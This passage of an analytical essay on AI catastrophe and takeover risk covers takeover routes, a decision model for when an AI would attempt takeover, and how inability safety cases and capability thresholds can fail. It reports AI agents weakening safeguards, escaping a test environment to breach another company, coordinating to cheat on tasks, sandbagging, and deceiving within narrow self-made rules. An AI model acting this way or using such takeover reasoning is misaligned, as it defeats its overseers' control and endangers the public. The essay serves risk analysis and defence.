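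Three of TakeOverBench's four scenarios require long-horizon planning, which needs this kind of judgement. A system that mistakes its own errors for discoveries will struggle to adapt a plan over weeks. The weaknesses therefore do seem to affect a capability that many routes require, at least for an AI acting alone, since a person who uses AI to cause harm can supply the judgement.

When AI systems overcome a weakness that blocks many routes to catastrophe, those routes can all open at once. For example, if planning is the last missing capability for three routes, all three open when AI systems become good enough at planning.

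### How fast are the gaps closing?

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Freelance projects done to a professional standard | 2.5% (at the benchmark's release) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

OpenAI's agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise isn't a clean measure of capability. The freelance figures are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The newer models also had better supporting software, which explains some of the gain.

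Progress in games has been similarly fast. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues that AI has been gaining new skills, though people often expect it to improve only at what it already does well. In 2021, AI could not reliably do arithmetic and could write only short snippets of code. It now writes code on its own and settles old mathematical conjectures. The essay doesn't predict which skills will come next. A past trend can't guarantee that any particular gap will close, but someone who relies on a current weakness needs a reason to think it will last.

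These success rates are still low for a long plan. If a plan has ten steps that each take a person four to eight hours, and an agent completes each one 35% of the time, it completes the plan without help about once in 36,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it completes the whole plan 35% of the time. This calculation treats the steps as more separate than they are, since an agent may notice a mistake and try again. A second try usually has little downside in research, but a failed step during an attack may alert the defenders.

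### Would an AI with few routes try?

An AI that could take over might still choose not to. Joseph Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover depends heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success, by a very wide variety of methods.

In this argument, having many routes to takeover and having easy ones both make an attempt more likely, but for different reasons. An AI might have *inhibitions*, things it strongly prefers not to do, such as lying or killing. If there are many ways to take over, it can probably find one that its inhibitions allow. If success is almost certain, it has little reason to fear the consequences of failure. With only a few difficult routes, its inhibitions and fear of failure could be enough to stop it.

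Carlsmith uses the example of an AI that wants to make a single paperclip and takes over the world to make sure the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9% sure the paperclip will exist. A successful takeover can raise that probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. If failure would mean losing the paperclip, an attempt makes sense only if the chance of failure is below 0.1%.

An AI with larger ambitions would accept more risk. Let G be what it would gain from a successful takeover, compared with its best peaceful alternative, and L what it would lose from a failed one. An attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success, p, satisfies

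p × G > (1 − p) × L.

If the loss is ten times the gain, p must be above 91%. Suppose also that inhibitions rule out nine routes in ten, and that each route's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If inhibitions and chances of success are independent, any given open route has about a 0.9% chance of being both acceptable to the AI and safe enough.

| Open routes | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
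|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one is worth attempting | 0.9% | 9% | 60% | Almost 100% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why variety matters so much to the classic argument, since an AI that would almost certainly reject any one route may well accept at least one if it has a hundred.

Inhibitions need not be independent across routes, however. If every route involves deceiving people, and the AI firmly refuses to deceive anyone, it won't attempt any of them, however many there are. Such an inhibition has the same effect as the absence of a requirement that all the routes share. Making it firm is difficult, since an AI might have a narrow idea of what counts as deception, and so find a plan that deceives people without breaking its own rule. EconoTimes mentions an October report in which OpenAI said that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards designed to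 flag problematic behaviour. This is a reason for caution about relying on an AI's restraint, although it was not an attempt at takeover.

Fear of failure also gives only limited protection. The AI relies on its own estimate of its chances, so an overconfident AI might make an attempt it should have rejected, though Carlsmith assumes the AI's estimates are reasonably accurate. A failed attempt could still kill many people. The peaceful alternative might also look poor to the AI if it expects its developers to replace it or a rival to act first, as in Sotala's scenario of many AIs that attack early. Carlsmith notes that people could influence the AI's decision by making the peaceful alternative better for it.

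None of this applies to people who want to use AI to cause a catastrophe. They have their own motives, and an AI's inhibitions help only if they make it refuse.

### Finding a route is also a capability

There may be many more routes to catastrophe than an AI knows about. Carlsmith's list of prerequisites includes a search for plans that considers takeover, and that search requires the AI to understand the world well enough to recognise the routes. An AI may therefore seem to have few options only because it is bad at finding them.

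Suppose 100 routes are open, with the same odds as in the table, and an AI has a 1% chance of noticing each one. Its chance of finding a route worth attempting is about 0.9%. If it becomes good enough to notice 10% of the routes, that chance rises to about 9%, and if it notices them all, to 60%. The increase comes entirely from better search, since the world and the AI's inhibitions stay the same.

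This is a good reply to anyone who expects routes to catastrophe to remain few, but it has limits. Better search can't find routes that don't exist. The AI must also recognise which plans would work, and this may be the harder part. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. An AI can often check a mathematical idea before relying on it, but it can't fully test a plan for taking over the world without carrying it out.

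An AI acting on its own has to find a route to catastrophe before it can take one, so being bad at finding routes blocks all of them. People can remove that protection by publishing a plan or giving the AI one. Defenders can use the same capability to look for open routes and close them. Carlsmith thinks that AIs too weak to take over easily could be very useful for this kind of work, including improving cybersecurity and researching how to keep later systems safe.

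## What must be shown to conclude that no route is open?

To show that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe, an evaluator must establish that it lacks at least one requirement of every route, including routes that nobody has described. Showing that the system could cause one only requires finding a single route for which it meets all the requirements.

Danger can still be hard to show in practice. Testers can't carry out a catastrophe, so they usually test the steps of a route one at a time. If a route has five steps and each test is right 95% of the time, independently, the chance that all five are right is 77%. A system may also help people more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.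 But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. More evidence about this route could settle whether it is open, but it could show that the system is safe only if there were no other routes.

### Ten tests or one

Suppose there are ten routes, and testers rule out each one with a separate test that is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten verdicts are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty routes, it is about 36%.

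Alternatively, the testers could show that the system lacks one requirement that all the routes share. This takes a single test, so the confidence is 95% whether there are ten routes or a thousand.

| Number of routes | Separate tests, independent errors | Separate tests, errors that never coincide | One test of a shared requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 95% |

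If the errors in the separate tests always happened together, those tests would also give 95% confidence that no route is open. With independent errors, each of ten tests would have to be right 99.5% of the time to give that confidence.

The single test gives 95% confidence only if every route needs the requirement. If an analyst is 80% sure of that, the argument guarantees only 76% confidence (0.8 × 0.95). At 60% sure, it guarantees 57%, slightly less than the ten separate tests give.

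The ten tests depend on a similar assumption, though, because they can't rule out an eleventh route. A list of routes is complete only if whoever wrote it thought of every route. A claim about a shared requirement can cover routes that nobody has thought of, if there is a general reason to think every route has that requirement. For example, any route that an AI follows by itself needs computing power.

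If no single requirement appears in every route, testers can look for a blocking set instead. They then have to show that the system lacks every member of the set. Their confidence in that conclusion is 90% for a set of two, the smallest number that blocks all of TakeOverBench's scenarios, and 77% for a set of five.

### How safety cases argue that a system is unable to cause harm

Developers can set out such reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument. In an *inability argument*, developers claim that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. The other three rely on control measures, the system's trustworthy behaviour and the judgement of AI advisers, respectively.

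An inability argument usually starts with a red team, people who act as attackers. They list strategies for causing a catastrophe and design "proxy tasks" that a system would have to be able to do in order to carry out those strategies. The developer then shows that the system fails these tasks even after extra training on them. Clymer and colleagues also require the red team to be about as good at finding strategies as the users and AI systems it is meant to anticipate, which is hard to achieve.

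Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply this method to cyberattacks, one route at a time, in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Each of their risk models combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur who uses AI to find flaws in critical infrastructure. To limit the work, they suggest testing at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. They argue that if a system can't help with those, it is unlikely to be a serious concern in the other risk models.

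This shortcut assumes that routes have a single order of difficulty. On a menu that contains only (9, 1) and (1, 9), neither route is easier than the other. An AI system might complete a route that people find hard but fail one that they find easy, because it is weak at the one capability that the easy route requires. The shortcut is therefore least reliable for systems with very uneven capabilities.

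Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relies instead on capabilities that it says every route requires. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) explains, the safety case argues that a misaligned AI would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It also argues that the model lacks at least one of these. If both are required, lacking either would block every route. Suppose tests find that both are absent, and each test is right 95% of the time, independently. The chance that both tests are wrong is 1 in 400, so most of the remaining doubt is about whether severe harm requires both capabilities.

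A single counterexample can refute a premise of this kind, and the reviewers offered two, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike outage shows that one change, made through ordinary channels, can cause severe harm before anybody stops it. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they don't show that a misaligned AI would get the same access.

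The reviewers also found only weak evidence that the model would lack either capability in real use, although the evidence was somewhat better for the tasks tested. They point out that developers want some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness because those abilities make a product more useful. A safety case that depends on the model lacking a capability is fragile if the developer is working to add it.

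OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

### Where inability arguments fail

Unlisted routes are the most obvious problem. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which together cover every possible attack. But nobody can test a system on an attack that nobody has imagined, so they propose that the developer watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. For novel attacks, the safety case therefore relies on a plan to respond instead of evidence that the system can't carry them out. They acknowledge that harm could come faster than the response,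 and that a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

A system's weakness also doesn't close a route if something else supplies the missing capability. CSIS compares an attacker to someone climbing a ladder to reach a gate. A state or a well-equipped laboratory already has many of the rungs, and AI may need to add only one or two. The same model can therefore open a route for an expert but not for a novice, so anyone arguing that no route is open has to specify who is using the model and what they already have.

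Tools can have the same effect. Clymer and colleagues doubt that a red team will find the best "scaffolding", the software that people build around a model to help it with a task. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers don't currently give customers a safety case for the model as a component. A company that adds its own tools therefore has little to base its own safety argument on.

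Other AI systems could also supply a missing capability. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS cites a timeline in which, weeks earlier, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating on tasks. A test of one isolated model would miss this kind of cooperation. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case describe a slower version, in which one model weakens a company's safeguards and a later model exploits the weakness. Each model might be unable to complete the route alone.

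Finally, a system may fail a test because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. Goemans and colleagues distinguish a lack of effort by the testers from *sandbagging*, in which a system deliberately does badly. Better prompts, tools and extra training can improve results greatly, and a state may have training data that the testers don't. Such a mistake can spoil many tests at once. If there is a 10% chance that the testers' whole method is too weak to reveal what a system can do, running ten more tests with that method won't reduce that chance. One remedy is to set the pass mark cautiously, so that a system that passes wouldn't become dangerous if it improved moderately after the test.

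### How complete is the list?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It concludes that many current risk models may in effect give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some possible scenarios. A lower bound can help compare safety measures or find the main routes, but a claim that a system is safe needs an upper bound, or at least a worst case.

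The experts had no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attacks, and it is harder to judge for loss of control, which has no historical examples.

Most of these models also assume independence, so even "lower bound" is only a rough description. A model that leaves out many routes could still overestimate the total risk if it treats overlapping routes as separate. Dropping the assumption is laborious because a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45.

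Jackson and colleagues favour using several models with different assumptions, since agreement between them should increase confidence. This helps less with missing routes, because if five teams all leave out the same scenario, their agreement is no evidence about it.

People are also poor at noticing what a list leaves out. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw the full tree, and others saw a version with three branches missing. They estimated what share of failures each branch caused. The instructions told both groups that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

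If readers of the shorter trees had allowed for the missing branches, they would have added those branches' shares to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results, including those from a repeat of the study with professional mechanics.

| Readers | Missing branches | Correct share for "all other problems" | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
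| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

"Correct" here means consistent with the answers of similar people who saw the full tree. On average, the first group of students moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience, as almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that description suggests, moving about two-fifths, but the group was small and still failed to account for most of the missing share.

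A second study found the same pattern. It also found that people who saw a shorter tree rated starting failures *from all causes* as less likely. The second finding matters more for AI risk because it suggests that leaving routes off a list may lower people's estimate of the total danger as well as their estimate for "other".

Later psychologists accepted the effect but questioned its cause. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. People may find it harder to think of causes that are out of sight (availability), may put a missing cause under one of the remaining branches (ambiguity), or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). These explanations call for different remedies. People who can't think of the missing routes need help finding them, while people who trust the list too much need to know how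 the entries were chosen.

Everyone in these experiments had probably heard of a flat battery. Routes to AI catastrophe are much less familiar than cars, so we have little reason to expect people to do better with them.

### Thresholds for each domain

In practice, companies mostly set danger thresholds for one domain at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, rather than trying to list every route. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument based on these company policies. The argument divides the claim of safety into several capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them.

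*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks that use them. Meta starts from outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had not specified a threshold.

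OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. A governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May explains how the company's practices fit Californian and EU rules, but keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was coming. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

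The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also works risk by risk. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They set criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable. The Code also calls for a judgement about overall risk, which allows companies to consider combinations. Its Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues note in a workshop paper that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

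Domain thresholds can miss a route that combines moderate capabilities. Suppose a company scores hacking, persuasion and biology from 0 to 10 and sets a threshold of 8 for each. If a route needs only 5 in all three, a system that scores 6 in all three can follow it without crossing any threshold.

In general, domain thresholds catch every dangerous system only if each route requires at least one capability at or above the threshold for its domain. A system below all the thresholds then lacks a required capability on every route. If one route's requirements are all below the thresholds, a system can meet them without reaching any threshold.

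Lowering all three thresholds to 5 would catch the system in the example, but it would also flag a system that scores 6 for hacking and 0 for everything else. A rule for the combination would avoid this false alarm, but it is hard to know which combinations matter. Four domains have 11 combinations of two or more, and ten have 1,013. Someone must also decide how much of each capability is dangerous.

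Real policies have gaps between categories. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found that the company's framework has separate thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment, but doesn't cover misuse and misalignment together. The Hugging Face breach shows that misaligned behaviour and dangerous skill can combine. But the models involved were very good at hacking, so the breach is not an example of middling capabilities adding up.

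Domain thresholds are still worth keeping. A company can test hacking skill with hacking tasks and ask cybersecurity experts what the results mean, but no comparable experts exist for most combinations of capabilities. The thresholds also cover the routes that researchers understand best, and they can lead to action. Once Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI could no longer rely on the model being unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, and the company's own rules required stronger safeguards.

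If capabilities tend to improve together, a system with middling abilities in every domain may soon cross one of the thresholds. That would limit how long a gap lasts, but a route that combines several capabilities could open before then. A sensible compromise is to keep the domain thresholds and add tests for a few combinations that researchers have specific reasons to fear.

### Closing a route or hardening a shared step

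Defenders can either close one route completely or increase the difficulty of a step that many routes share. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a 10% chance of being open. Eight of them share a step that a system has a 50% chance of managing, and each of the eight also has its own requirements, which the system has a 20% chance of meeting. The shared step, the eight sets of requirements, and the other two routes are all independent of one another.

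| Measure | Chance that at least one route is open |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Close one of the eight routes | 51% |
| Close one of the two separate routes | 47% |
| Make the shared step half as likely to succeed | 36% |
| Make the shared step impossible | 19% |

Closing one of the eight routes reduces the risk only a little because seven similar ones remain. Halving the chance of success at the shared step reduces it far more, even though this doesn't close any route for certain. But the risk can't fall below 19% unless defenders also deal with the two separate routes.

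Closing a route is a better choice than making the shared step harder if that route carries much of the risk. If one of the separate routes had a 40% chance of being open instead of 10%, the overall risk would be 68%. Closing that route would lower it to 47%, while halving the chance of success at the shared step would lower it only to 57%.

Hardening a shared step also works against unlisted routes that need the same step, an advantage the table leaves out. But if the defence fails, it fails for every route that needs that step. Defenders who rely on one shared step therefore have a strong reason to test its defence often and to keep some protection elsewhere.

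DNA synthesis is a real example. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and the sequences they request, which could stop many plans for a biological weapon, whichever pathogen they involve and whichever AI model helped with the design. CSIS recommends expanding the US screening framework, which dates from 2023. A revision due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. Screening would not stop someone who already has a dangerous pathogen, or affect routes that run entirely through computer networks.
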